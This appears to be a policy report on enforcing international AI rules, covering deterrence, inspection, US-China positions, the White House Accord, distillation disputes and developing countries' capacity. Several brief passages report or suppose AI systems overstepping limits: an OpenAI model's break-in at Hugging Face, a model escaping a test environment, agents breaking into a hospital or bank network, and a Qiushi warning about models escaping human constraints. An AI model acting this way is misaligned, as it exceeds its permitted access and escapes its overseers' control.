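With a $50 billion penalty, inspectors need at least a 40% chance of detecting the breach to remove A's expected profit. They can reach 40% by combining weak methods. If three independent checks each have a 25% chance of catching A, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.75³, or about 58%. The chance would be lower if the checks tended to fail together, for example because they all relied on A's own declarations.

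A penalty deters less if governments might not impose it. Suppose inspectors have a 60% chance of detecting the breach, but A thinks there is only an even chance that other countries will then cut trade. A's expected loss falls from $30 billion to $15 billion, and the breach is profitable again. Given the Security Council's deadlock over Iran, a government friendly with a permanent member might reasonably expect to escape UN sanctions.

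False accusations also weaken deterrence. If inspectors wrongly accused A 20% of the time when it obeyed the rules, A would face an expected loss of $10 billion for complying. Breaking the rules would raise that loss to $30 billion, but the $20 billion increase would only equal the gain, so A would have no financial reason to comply.

Delay is the most serious problem for AI. In the last two rows of the table, A finishes the model before anyone responds and gains a lasting military or commercial lead worth another $40 billion. Its total gain is then $60 billion, so the $50 billion penalty would no longer deter it even if detection were certain. At a 60% chance of detection, the penalty would have to exceed $100 billion.

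Inspectors who can stop the work early can make a breach unprofitable without a larger penalty. Suppose they still have a 60% chance of catching A, but now do so before the model is finished, so that A gains nothing if caught. A's expected gain falls to 40% of $60 billion, or $24 billion, while its expected penalty remains $30 billion, leaving an expected loss of $6 billion. Monitoring training while it happens may therefore deter breaches more effectively than threatening harsher sanctions afterwards.

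A leader who believes a rival is already cheating may see a secret project as protection and accept a heavy penalty. Verification can make a breach less attractive by showing that the rival is complying. It will not deter a government that values a lead in AI more than anything other countries could take away. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, tested a bomb in 2006 and kept its weapons through years of UN sanctions.

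### How well the nuclear comparison holds

People who want an IAEA for AI argue that inspectors could track the thousands of chips a state needs to train a frontier model, much as nuclear inspectors track the uranium and plutonium needed to build a bomb. Scher and colleagues note that the IAEA already uses more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals, so remote monitoring of sensitive sites is routine.

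Software is the main difficulty because a trained model, unlike plutonium, can be copied, and inspectors could never account for every copy once the model was public.

Supporters of chip controls reply that an agreement should stop the training of a dangerous model before there is a finished model to copy. Even a state with a stolen model would need many chips to run it for millions of users or to operate large teams of AI agents. This is a good answer for models that do not yet exist, but it is weaker for models that are already dangerous, because Scher and colleagues think it is much harder to verify what an existing model is doing than whether someone is training a new one. A small group might also need only a few chips to run a stolen model for one attack.

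Another difference is that the world has about 440 nuclear power reactors, while businesses, hospitals and universities almost everywhere use AI chips, so inspectors would have to enter many ordinary workplaces. The chemical weapons treaty is a closer match. Its inspectors regularly visit private factories that make ordinary products from chemicals that could also be used in weapons, and the chemical industry has accepted this for decades.

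Converting a chemical plant to produce a weapon takes time and leaves physical traces, but a data centre can switch from running a model to training one within minutes. An annual visit to a data centre would therefore reveal very little. Data centres would need continuous monitoring, which depends on the taps and sensors that are not ready.

The rules would also have to change faster than nuclear rules. The IAEA has long used 8 kilograms of plutonium as the approximate amount from which a state might make a bomb, but the compute needed for a dangerous model falls as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research into better algorithms as well as the use of chips. Such restrictions might slow the decline, but inspectors would have to judge what scientists are working on and could easily mistake useful research for a violation.

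The number of sites to inspect would depend heavily on where governments set the limit. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. The number above 10 megawatts has surely grown since, but it is comparable to the roughly 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations that the IAEA oversees, so an inspectorate modelled on the IAEA could plausibly watch the largest sites. If better algorithms made the smaller ones dangerous too, it would need many times as many inspectors, or equipment that governments trusted enough to replace them.

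## Would the United States and China accept outside enforcement?

Neither government has agreed to let an outside body inspect or punish its AI companies. The United States openly rejects the idea. China supports global governance under the UN but expects each state to regulate its own companies. The history of arms control suggests that both could accept narrow limits if each could check the other's compliance, but would resist giving an international body final authority.

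Almost every developer of frontier models is American or Chinese, so a rule requiring these developers to test or pause a model depends on the two governments enforcing it at home. Either government can veto sanctions in the Security Council, and both can retaliate against countries that act alone. In February 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum, *Defending American Companies and Innovators From Overseas Extortion and Unfair Fines and Penalties*, that threatened tariffs on countries whose taxes, fines or rules single out American technology companies. The EU can still fine an American developer under the AI Act, but it has to consider the risk of tariffs on European exports.

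### What the United States has told other governments

When the Security Council debated AI in September 2025, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies" to take central control of the technology. A day earlier, Trump had told the General Assembly that his administration would develop an AI system to help verify the ban on biological weapons, but the offer did not include checks on AI itself.

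The United States voted against the UN's Scientific Panel in February 2026. That month, at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, Kratsios repeated that the administration rejected global governance of AI. Guterres argued at the same summit that no nation could fully understand AI's implications on its own, according to Common Dreams.

The American position has changed before. Under President Biden, the United States drafted the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, and a later president could return to that approach.

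### The White House Accord

At home, the Trump administration relies on companies' promises. On 29 September 2026 Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's name for AI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as a one-page pact that formalises self-regulation. It has four parts, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*:

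- internal controls that track a model's abilities in sensitive areas such as biology and can block it from launching cyberattacks
- a dedicated team to manage those controls
- an external auditor to verify that they work
- an independent board committee to review the auditors' reports and oversee repairs

The companies had already adopted several of these practices. They had no deadlines until 3 December, when they agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

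| Deadline | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| End of 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team, appoint an outside auditor, and publish a plan and schedule for technical controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt basic in-house standards for the controls and, if possible, have independent board members review whether it is keeping to the Accord |

Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline. Each company also hires its own auditor, which may hesitate to criticise a client it wants to keep.

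If one of the six companies has no auditor by 1 January, no official can fine it or take its model off the market for that reason. The company would face bad publicity and a difficult meeting with the task force. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", and Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it.

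Other laws might still lead to a penalty. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that mislead consumers by breaking public promises, although Trump omitted it from his list of agencies that would deal with AI misuse. California could fine a large developer that wrote the audit into its published safety plan and then skipped it. If a badly supervised model did damage, the victims could sue. OpenAI already faces a class action over its models' break-in at Hugging Face, according to Duball. The Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, but it used export controls, which do not depend on any accord.

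The Accord's signatories left open the possibility of turning its four steps into law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the Accord "a start". But Trump opposes federal legislation and Congress is at an impasse. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argued in NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that reducing the risks would require strong legal liability, regulation and a change in how developers compete. Even if Congress wrote the Accord into law, none of its four steps would give a foreign government the right to see an auditor's report.

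### China's organisation and China's law

In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China backed talks on creating an international AI institution under the UN. It also called on states to respect one another's sovereignty and opposed exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI development, which was probably a complaint about American chip controls. China could easily accept an institution that advised governments and helped them coordinate, but sending inspectors to a Chinese data centre without the government's consent would conflict with China's idea of sovereignty.

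Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. A year later, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where it will be based. The United States did not join. The founders include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Brazil and Ethiopia, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026).

Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that, under the agreement, the organisation will uphold the purposes of the UN Charter and promote cooperation to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair". It is not part of the UN, however, and China Economic Review describes it as a push to shape global technology governance outside the UN system. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Guterres attended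 the signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of China's 2023 initiative.

The organisation's stated aims do not include inspecting or penalising members. President Xi Jinping's most concrete pledge at the launch was to provide 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years. The members could later agree to common standards and check one another's compliance. But without the United States as a member, the organisation would have no authority over American developers, and the US government would probably ignore its findings.

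China regulates its own companies through domestic law. Most companies that offer a chatbot to the Chinese public must already pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator. On 3 November 2026 the state planning agency said China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site ifeng. Chinese officials would enforce the new law, and other governments would have to rely on those officials' own account of how well they enforced it.

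That month Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

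Party editors choose carefully what Qiushi prints, so publication there suggests that the leadership at least tolerates open discussion of losing control of AI, though it does not commit China to accept limits or inspections. But a government that thinks an accident in an American laboratory could kill its own citizens has a selfish reason to want checks there, and it could hardly demand them without accepting some in return.

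### What the two governments have agreed with each other

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they set up no way to check whether either side complied.

AI came up again in trade talks shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) reports that during the visit, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House's wording, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is almost the same but uses "SI" instead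 of "AI". The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

The next exchange was due in November. On 11 November, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the dialogue was under way.

Neither government's announcement in September explained what counts as an incident or who has to report one. Suppose an American company's AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese hospital's network. American officials could use the channel to explain that the break-in was not an attack and describe how the agent got in. That might prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but nobody would decide whether the company had been careless. The channel also works only if the other side answers. China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart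 in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

The two leaders also seem to want different things from the talks. China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026). Four days after the summit ended, Trump told reporters he had not wanted to do anything with China on AI, "because we're leading", NPR reported.

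### The dispute over distillation

Distillation means training a model on another model's outputs. Developers often distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is about Chinese companies distilling American models without permission.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. In September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

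The American side complains that the Chinese companies benefit from very expensive research for little money. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers' use of outputs to build competing models. Copying also raises a safety concern, because a copy can acquire the original's abilities without its safeguards.

In talks with the United States in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). Chinese developers can add that American companies trained their models on huge amounts of other people's writing without asking. The two sides also disagree about how much distillation matters. An American official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason the gap between American and Chinese models has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one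 factor among several.

Anthropic can detect suspicious accounts in its logs, but outsiders cannot check an accusation of distillation without seeing those logs, and a Chinese company can deny that the accounts were its own. There is also no obvious court or international body to decide the dispute. Distillation is not itself illegal, and no treaty forbids it. Anthropic could sue for breach of contract in California, but it might then need a Chinese court to collect any damages. The World Trade Organization hears disputes between governments about trade secrets, but an answer that a chatbot gives to any customer is hard to call a secret. Even if the United States won there, China could appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has had too few judges to hear cases since December 2019.

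The United States could punish the companies anyway, such as by cutting off their chip supplies. It would then be both accuser and judge, and China could respond with its own controls, as it did with rare-earth exports in 2025. The two governments might find it easier to agree on a narrower rule. They could ban companies from using false identities to get around a developer's limits, and let engineers from both countries examine the logs when one side complains. They have not announced such an arrangement.

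### What others can do without them

The United States and China did not sign the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, nor did Google or Meta. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November 2026. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate", according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The Paris Call has no deadlines or common risk limits.

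Two leading American developers made a promise to foreign governments that their own government did not make. If another OpenAI model escaped from a test environment, OpenAI might alert French officials. But OpenAI could decide that outside testing was not appropriate for a particular model, and the French government could not penalise the company under the Paris Call.

The six governments could give the promises more force by making them conditions of public contracts. France, for example, could refuse to buy AI for its hospitals from any developer that would not allow outside tests, and it would not need anyone's permission. Google and Meta would then have a commercial reason to accept the conditions, though a Chinese developer that gave its model away would have much less reason to.

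### Does rivalry make enforcement impossible?

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX all said that AI development needed to slow down. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, identify competition at home and abroad, profit and Trump's resistance as the obstacles. The pessimistic argument about the two governments goes roughly like this:

1. Each thinks a lead in AI could be decisive, so it will not accept a limit on itself.
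2. Neither can tell whether the other is cheating.
3. Neither will let foreigners inspect its laboratories.
4. Nobody can punish either of them for cheating.

If all four claims are true, an agreement between the United States and China would be worthless. Arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union suggests that each claim is too strong, though some apply better to AI than they did to missiles.

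The United States and the Soviet Union also believed that their weapons could decide a war. Yet in 1972, while American forces were still fighting in Vietnam, they froze their numbers of long-range missile launchers and limited their missile defences. They were roughly equal by then, and neither expected to win the race outright. But Trump thinks the United States is ahead in AI and describes a race with no second place, according to NPR. A country that is behind may refuse limits too. China has declined to join nuclear arms talks with the United States and Russia, whose arsenals are several times larger than its own. The United States and China may therefore not accept limits on AI until both doubt that they can win, or until an accident frightens them.

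Under the 1972 agreements, the United States and the Soviet Union counted each other's missile launchers by satellite instead of inspecting silos, and each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. Satellites can also find large data centres, but they cannot show whether the chips inside are training a banned model. On this point, the pessimists have a stronger case about AI than they would have had about missiles.

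The case against outside enforcement is weaker for inspection. Soviet leaders treated on-site inspection as spying for decades, then accepted it in the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles. American inspectors were stationed outside a missile factory in Votkinsk for 13 years, and Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Each side could check that no banned missiles left the factory without learning everything about how the permitted ones were built. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a monitor that measured how much training a data centre did without revealing the model.

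Rivals can also punish each other without a court. In 1983 American intelligence discovered a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk that violated the limits on missile defences. The United States refused to conclude a new treaty on long-range nuclear weapons while the radar stood. In 1989 the Soviet government admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle it.

That pressure worked because the Soviet leadership wanted the next treaty, and it failed when Russia no longer valued the bargain enough. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a missile that the 1987 treaty banned. Russia denied it, and the treaty ended in 2019. The last treaty limiting the two countries' nuclear arsenals expired in February 2026. The United States and China could enforce an AI agreement on each other in the same way for as long as both wanted to keep it, but other countries would have no say in whether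 they did.

### Accepting limits and accepting inspection

A government can accept a limit without accepting inspection, or the other way round. The United States and China have done both:

| Arrangement | Limit | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Biden and Xi's agreement on AI and nuclear weapons, 2024 | Humans keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Nobody |
| IAEA inspections in both countries | None on their nuclear arsenals | IAEA inspectors, at civilian sites each government offers |
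| Chemical Weapons Convention | No chemical weapons | International inspectors |

The chemical weapons treaty is the best evidence that both countries would accept outside inspectors. Its inspectors watched the United States destroy its declared stockpile, which was finished in 2023, and they visit chemical plants in both countries. But American law lets the president refuse an inspection that could threaten national security, and it bars inspectors from sending samples to laboratories abroad. The United States had also decided to give up its chemical weapons before the treaty took effect, so complying did little to reduce its military power, whereas it has made no such decision about AI.

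Both governments would probably accept some limits on AI more readily than any inspection. Neither wants a model to help terrorists make a pathogen, so both could require their developers to prevent it. But China might fear that American inspectors in its data centres would look for smuggled chips, and an American company would fear that Chinese inspectors would learn how its models work.

Each government could instead test its own companies' models for an agreed list of dangers and share the results with the other. The other side could repeat some of the tests without entering a laboratory. The US government's AI testing centre evaluated DeepSeek's models in 2025 and didn't need China's help, because DeepSeek publishes their weights. Chinese testers could not easily do the same with Claude unless the American side gave them access, because Anthropic keeps Claude's weights secret and does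 not offer the model in China.

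## How do developing countries shape shared rules, and can they apply them?

Developing countries have enough votes to start negotiations at the United Nations and influence a treaty's terms, but they cannot make the United States or China accept limits on AI. Many also lack the investigators, equipment and laws to apply existing rules. This shortage affects richer countries too, because a criminal can work from any country whose police cannot answer a request for evidence.

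### Votes in the General Assembly

The Group of 77, the main alliance of developing countries at the UN, had 77 members when it began in 1964 and has 134 today. It has 132 of the General Assembly's 193 votes, because Palestine has no vote and China supports the group but does not consider itself a member. The Assembly decides its most important questions by two-thirds of the countries voting, or 129 if they all vote, so the group could pass any resolution without other countries' votes.

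The members of the Group of 77, the bloc of developing countries at the UN, seldom all vote. When the General Assembly approved the appointments to the Scientific Panel on AI in February 2026, 72 countries did not vote, according to the South Centre (2026), a Geneva think tank run by developing countries. Paraguay, which belongs to the group, voted against.

A majority of countries can put a subject on the agenda, set up a forum and decide who sits in it, but it cannot bind a country that objects. In 2017, 122 countries, most of them developing, voted to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons. The treaty took effect in January 2021, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined. A treaty on frontier AI models that developing countries adopted over American and Chinese objections would likewise not cover most of the leading developers.

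### What changed in the Hanoi Convention

Developing countries had more influence over the Hanoi Convention, because the major powers disagreed about it and needed their votes. In December 2019 the Assembly voted 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, to start work on Russia's proposal. The United States and the EU's members opposed it, so developing countries supplied most of the majority. An Algerian diplomat, Faouzia Boumaiza Mebarki, chaired the negotiations and prepared the drafts. In 2021 Brazil won an amendment that required a two-thirds majority when governments could not reach consensus, which made it hard for either Russia's supporters or Western countries to push a text through.

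The clearest change is a chapter on technical assistance, which the older Budapest Convention does not have. Article 54 requires parties to consider giving one another training, expertise and, on terms both sides accept, technology, with particular attention to developing countries' needs. The duty is weak, because a rich country could comply by considering a request and turning it down.

Governments compromised on scope. The list of offences stayed fairly short, as Western countries wanted, but the convention lets countries share electronic evidence of any serious crime. That suits countries outside the Budapest system, whose police need phone and email records for kidnappings and drug cases as well as for hacking.

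Viet Nam offered to host the signing, and the convention names Hanoi as the venue. Representatives of more than 110 countries and international organisations attended, according to Việt Nam News. When Viet Nam became the third country to ratify, its UN ambassador described hosting the signing and ratifying the treaty as parts of one effort to bring it into force early. Rights groups objected to the venue because Viet Nam imprisons people for criticising the government online.

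The Hanoi Convention has also attracted African countries that never joined the Budapest Convention. INTERPOL counted 21 African signatories in its 2026 Africa report, compared with 13 African countries that had ratified the Budapest Convention. But signing is easier than ratifying, and none of the Hanoi Convention's first three parties is African.

### What changed in the Global Dialogue

Zambia and Sweden led the negotiations on the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement behind the Global Dialogue. Costa Rica and Spain then led the talks on the resolution that created the Dialogue. Under that resolution, one of the Dialogue's two Co-Chairs comes from a developing country. El Salvador filled that role in Geneva, alongside Estonia.

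The change brought in many governments that had been left out. According to Inter Press Service, the Scientific Panel found that 118 countries, mostly developing ones, take no part in the major discussions of AI governance, and that fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. Guterres later said that 111 of the countries at the Geneva meeting had never joined any discussion of AI before.

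The newcomers' effect on the outcome is harder to show. As Aneja and Gupta point out, more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, but campaign groups and other civil society bodies sent the largest share, so the figure is weak evidence of what governments achieved. However, two of the four themes in the Co-Chairs' summary concern development and unequal capacity, which governments had ranked first. The United States took little or no part in the meeting, so a delegate from Malawi had little chance to question the government that oversees most of the leading developers.

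### The Bridgetown summit

Barbados and the UN held the Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. More than 250 people attended from governments, technology companies, AI safety institutes, universities and campaign groups, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language service. The organisers had not planned a negotiated text, and military AI was not on the agenda.

The summit issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. According to Xinhua's summary, it urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in developing countries' ability to build and manage AI. Participants also wanted countries to have a basic level of computing power from regional pools of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train and run AI models. Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados said participants had urged support for an international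 initiative to keep frontier models under human control. According to Telecompaper, Finland's minister Lulu Ranne saw this as a response to the call by her president and Norway's prime minister.

In a brief published the day before, the Scientific Panel recommended that countries test AI systems in their own languages to find where they fail or become unsafe. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles. Mottley wanted frontier developers to be liable, and agreed that a developer should compensate a Barbadian bank for a break-in by one of the developer's AI agents. She also wanted her government to have a "kill switch" to shut out the developer's models in a crisis.

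| Proposal | Who could carry it out | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Regional pools of GPUs | Donors and a host country | Running costs after the first grant |
| Tests in local languages | Universities and small national teams | Few trained testers |
| Human control of frontier models | Governments where the developers are based | The United States and China have not agreed to outside limits |
| Liability and an emergency cut-off | Any government that buys AI | Small countries have little bargaining power |

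Mottley's idea is the most practical of these for a small state because it needs no new treaty. "It has to be a condition of the sale," she said. Barbados could refuse to buy a model for its hospitals unless the seller agreed to suspend the service on request, pay for damage its agents caused and submit disputes to arbitration. Courts generally won't collect a foreign government's fines, but most countries have joined a 1958 treaty under which their courts enforce arbitration awards. Barbados might therefore be able to collect damages in California.

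A contract would still leave gaps. An agent that attacked a Barbadian bank would probably run on servers abroad under someone else's account, so cutting off access in Barbados would not stop it. The bank might also have no contract with the developer. Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people, so a seller that disliked the terms could stop selling there without losing much business.

Small states can reduce that last problem by buying together. Governments in the Eastern Caribbean have bought medicines jointly since 1986 and pay less as a result. President Emmanuel Macron of France proposed something similar on a larger scale in a video message to the summit. He said 18 heads of state and government had signed the Paris Call, and that access to markets should depend on accepting its principles.

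Mottley has campaigned for contract terms before. In 2022 she urged lenders to let countries suspend debt payments after a natural disaster, and the World Bank began offering such clauses the following year. The bank could agree because it wanted to lend to those countries and the clause cost it little. An AI company might accept an emergency cut-off for the same reasons, but unlimited liability would be a much bigger concession.

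### Regional plans and India's summit

In July 2024, the African Union adopted a Continental AI Strategy that runs to 2030. In it, the Union asks governments to build skills and infrastructure, attract investment and reduce AI's risks, partly through national laws and technical standards. The strategy isn't a treaty, so governments have no legal duty to follow it. The Union does have a binding treaty on cybersecurity and data protection, the Malabo Convention of 2014, but it took nine years to get the 15 ratifications it needed to take effect. An African treaty on AI safety could easily take as long.

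Caribbean governments are also working on AI policy as a region. In June 2026 ministers from the Caribbean Community (CARICOM) endorsed an AI policy roadmap, according to CPA UK's *Caribbean AI Workshop Outcome Statements*. A month later the Caribbean Telecommunications Union called for a regional framework to guide how countries develop and use AI, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *Caribbean charts united course for artificial intelligence* (2026).

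India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. It was the fourth in a series that Britain began in 2023 and the first in a developing country, according to The Daily Tribune's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’*. Prime Minister Narendra Modi told leaders that AI should respect countries' control of their own data, follow transparent "glass-box" safety rules and rest on clear human values, according to Digital Watch's *Leaders’ Plenary* (2026). A glass-box rule would let outsiders see how a developer makes its system safe.

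The final declaration did not make that a duty. The Star's *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026) reports that 86 countries signed it, including the United States and China, but that it contained only voluntary initiatives and no concrete commitment to regulate. The United States had refused to sign the previous year's statement, and India secured its signature this time with a less demanding text.

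India also has a shared pool of GPUs, which the smaller countries at Bridgetown were asking for. Its government rents them out at subsidised prices and had more than 38,000 by late 2025. Researchers can use such a pool to test open-weight models without paying commercial rates. A Caribbean or West African pool could be far smaller and still support safety tests, which usually need much less computing power than training a large model.

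Donors have started to pay for some of this. Britain is funding a public computing cluster for AI at the University of Cape Town and AI work in more than 40 African languages, according to Digital Watch's *Responsible AI for Shared Prosperity* (2026). Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a UN-supported network of AI training centres started by Saudi Arabia and Kenya. Guterres has asked governments and companies to contribute much more through a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building.

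### Where developing countries disagree

Developing countries disagree most about how much control governments should have over information. In August 2024, at the last session of the Hanoi Convention negotiations, Iran asked for a vote on deleting the clause that stops governments from reading the treaty as permission to suppress human rights. Twenty-three countries, including Russia, India, Sudan and Venezuela, voted to delete it, while 102 voted to keep it and 26 abstained. Only about 60 UN members are outside the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries, so more than 40 developing countries must have voted to keep the clause even if every non-member did too.

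The same dispute goes on inside individual countries, where a new law can help police answer a foreign request for evidence but also help them watch a journalist. Interpol lists Zambia's 2025 cybercrime law and Kenya's amendments to its own law as signs of progress. But in April 2025 the US embassy in Zambia warned Americans that a companion law allowed sweeping interception of their communications, and Kenya's High Court suspended parts of the amendments within days of the president signing them.

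Governments also differ on whether to put access to AI ahead of safety. Many want cheap models and computing power soon, and see safety rules as something rich countries can afford. Aneja and Gupta, who work at an Indian research group, object that people who hold this view assume more AI is always good and avoid asking who profits from a "brittle and risky technology". Mottley thinks the two goals cannot be separated. She told the summit that a country that cannot understand and regulate AI systems cannot protect its people.

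She is largely right about AI services that a country buys. Suppose a health ministry wants nurses to use a chatbot in Chichewa, a language of Malawi and its neighbours. It needs people who can check whether the advice in Chichewa is correct, and the same people can check whether it is dangerous. But the conflict is real for open-weight models. A ministry with little money wants the most capable free model it can get, and if that model can also help someone make a weapon, a rule against publishing it would take away the ministry's best option.

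The Group of 77 includes countries in very different positions. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, both members, are building huge data centres with American chips. A treaty that capped the compute used to train AI models could cost them billions of dollars but would cost Barbados almost nothing. The group will probably find it easier to agree on requests for training and equipment than on any limit.

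### Police, laboratories and laws

The best figures on capacity come from Interpol's survey of 36 African countries about 2025:

| What the countries or agencies reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Not enough digital forensic tools | 94% |
| Cross-border cooperation is the biggest barrier to successful investigations | 89% |
| A dedicated cybercrime law | 83% |
| Inadequate budgets, equipment and specialist staff | 78% |
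| Slow exchange of data between agencies | 72% |
| Forensic units with working knowledge of AI-driven threats | 22% |
| A cybercrime unit with more than 100 staff | 17% |

Seventeen per cent of the 36 countries is about six. Many of the other countries have units of fewer than ten people, who must deal with every kind of online crime. The agencies that gave these answers would like bigger budgets, so they may overstate the need. But the staff numbers are very low, and they are less a matter of opinion than the other answers.

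Many African countries also lack basic record-keeping systems. In Interpol's previous survey, only 30% of African countries had a system for reporting incidents and 29% had one for storing digital evidence, according to We Are Tech Africa's *Cybercrime Now Makes Up 30% of Crimes in West and East Africa*. Interpol found similar gaps in forensic tools, training and technical skill across Asia and the South Pacific.

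Laws have improved faster than countries' ability to apply them. Seventeen African countries passed or amended cybercrime laws in 2025. South Sudan's parliament, for example, created a cybercrime department in the justice ministry. Some countries' laws still don't criminalise making deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings or images of people. These countries may have to refuse a foreign request about a deepfake unless another offence, such as fraud, covers the case.

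Comparable figures are much scarcer for prosecutions than for arrests, but Nigeria shows what a well-staffed agency can do. In December 2024 its Economic and Financial Crimes Commission raided a building in Lagos and arrested 792 people over romance and cryptocurrency scams, including 148 Chinese and 40 Filipino nationals. By late August 2025 Nigeria had convicted and deported about 100 foreigners in such cases. The commission reported more than 4,000 convictions in 2024, though these cover every kind of financial crime. Few of Nigeria's neighbours have an agency nearly as large.

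Training has become more regular. In December 2025, Interpol's UK-funded African programme taught investigators in Harare to extract evidence from phones. At another of its workshops, East African police practised tracing cryptocurrency. About 300 experts from 31 countries trained together in Nairobi. A cybersecurity school in Dakar now teaches investigation through a set curriculum, which may last longer than a one-week course.

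It is not clear how much this has changed. Interpol reports how many workshops it held and how many people took part, but not how many trainees later used their skills in a case that reached court. The joint operations are better evidence, because police in 16 to 19 countries carried out the arrests themselves. But trained officers often cannot work without software licences that need renewing every year, and Britain pays for much of the programme. If Britain cut its aid budget, some of the tools would stop working, though the officers would keep their skills.

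Regulators have even less capacity to begin with. At a briefing before the Bridgetown summit, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, cited a World Bank count of 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones, according to Global Issues. There are about 25 low-income countries, so most have no team. These teams handle ordinary cyberattacks. Testing a frontier model takes rarer skills, and even the European Commission had only 36 people in the unit that does it.

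### One evidence request in a small ministry

Suppose country B, where the hosting firm in the hypothetical voice-cloning fraud is based, is a small low-income state. Two lawyers in its justice ministry handle every foreign request, and its cybercrime unit has seven officers. The firm deletes its usage logs after 90 days, and country D's prosecutor asks for them 20 days after the fraud.

She writes to the address on an old list, but the official named there has retired. D's embassy finds the right office two weeks later, on day 34. The request is in D's language, and translation takes until day 44. The lawyer who receives it has handled few cybercrime cases and isn't sure whether cloning a voice is an offence in B, so she asks the attorney general's office. It replies on day 58 that the fraud law covers it.

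The hosting firm will not release anything without a court order. The judge who hears such applications is also hearing murder trials, and does not sign the order until day 79. Police serve it, and the firm hands over the logs on day 86. The firm would have deleted them on day 90, so a one-week delay in the hearing would have lost them.

The unit now has to copy the files and record who has handled them, so that a court in D will accept them. The unit's licence for its forensic software has lapsed. D receives the logs on day 121, learns that the user was in country C, and has to start the process again there.

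Nobody in B refused to help, and 101 days is quick for such a request. The delays in the example match the causes Interpol gives for slow legal assistance in Africa, such as unclear points of contact, complicated administration and officials who do not know the international rules well. Interpol also reports that telecom companies often refuse to release records without a court order, and getting one can take weeks.

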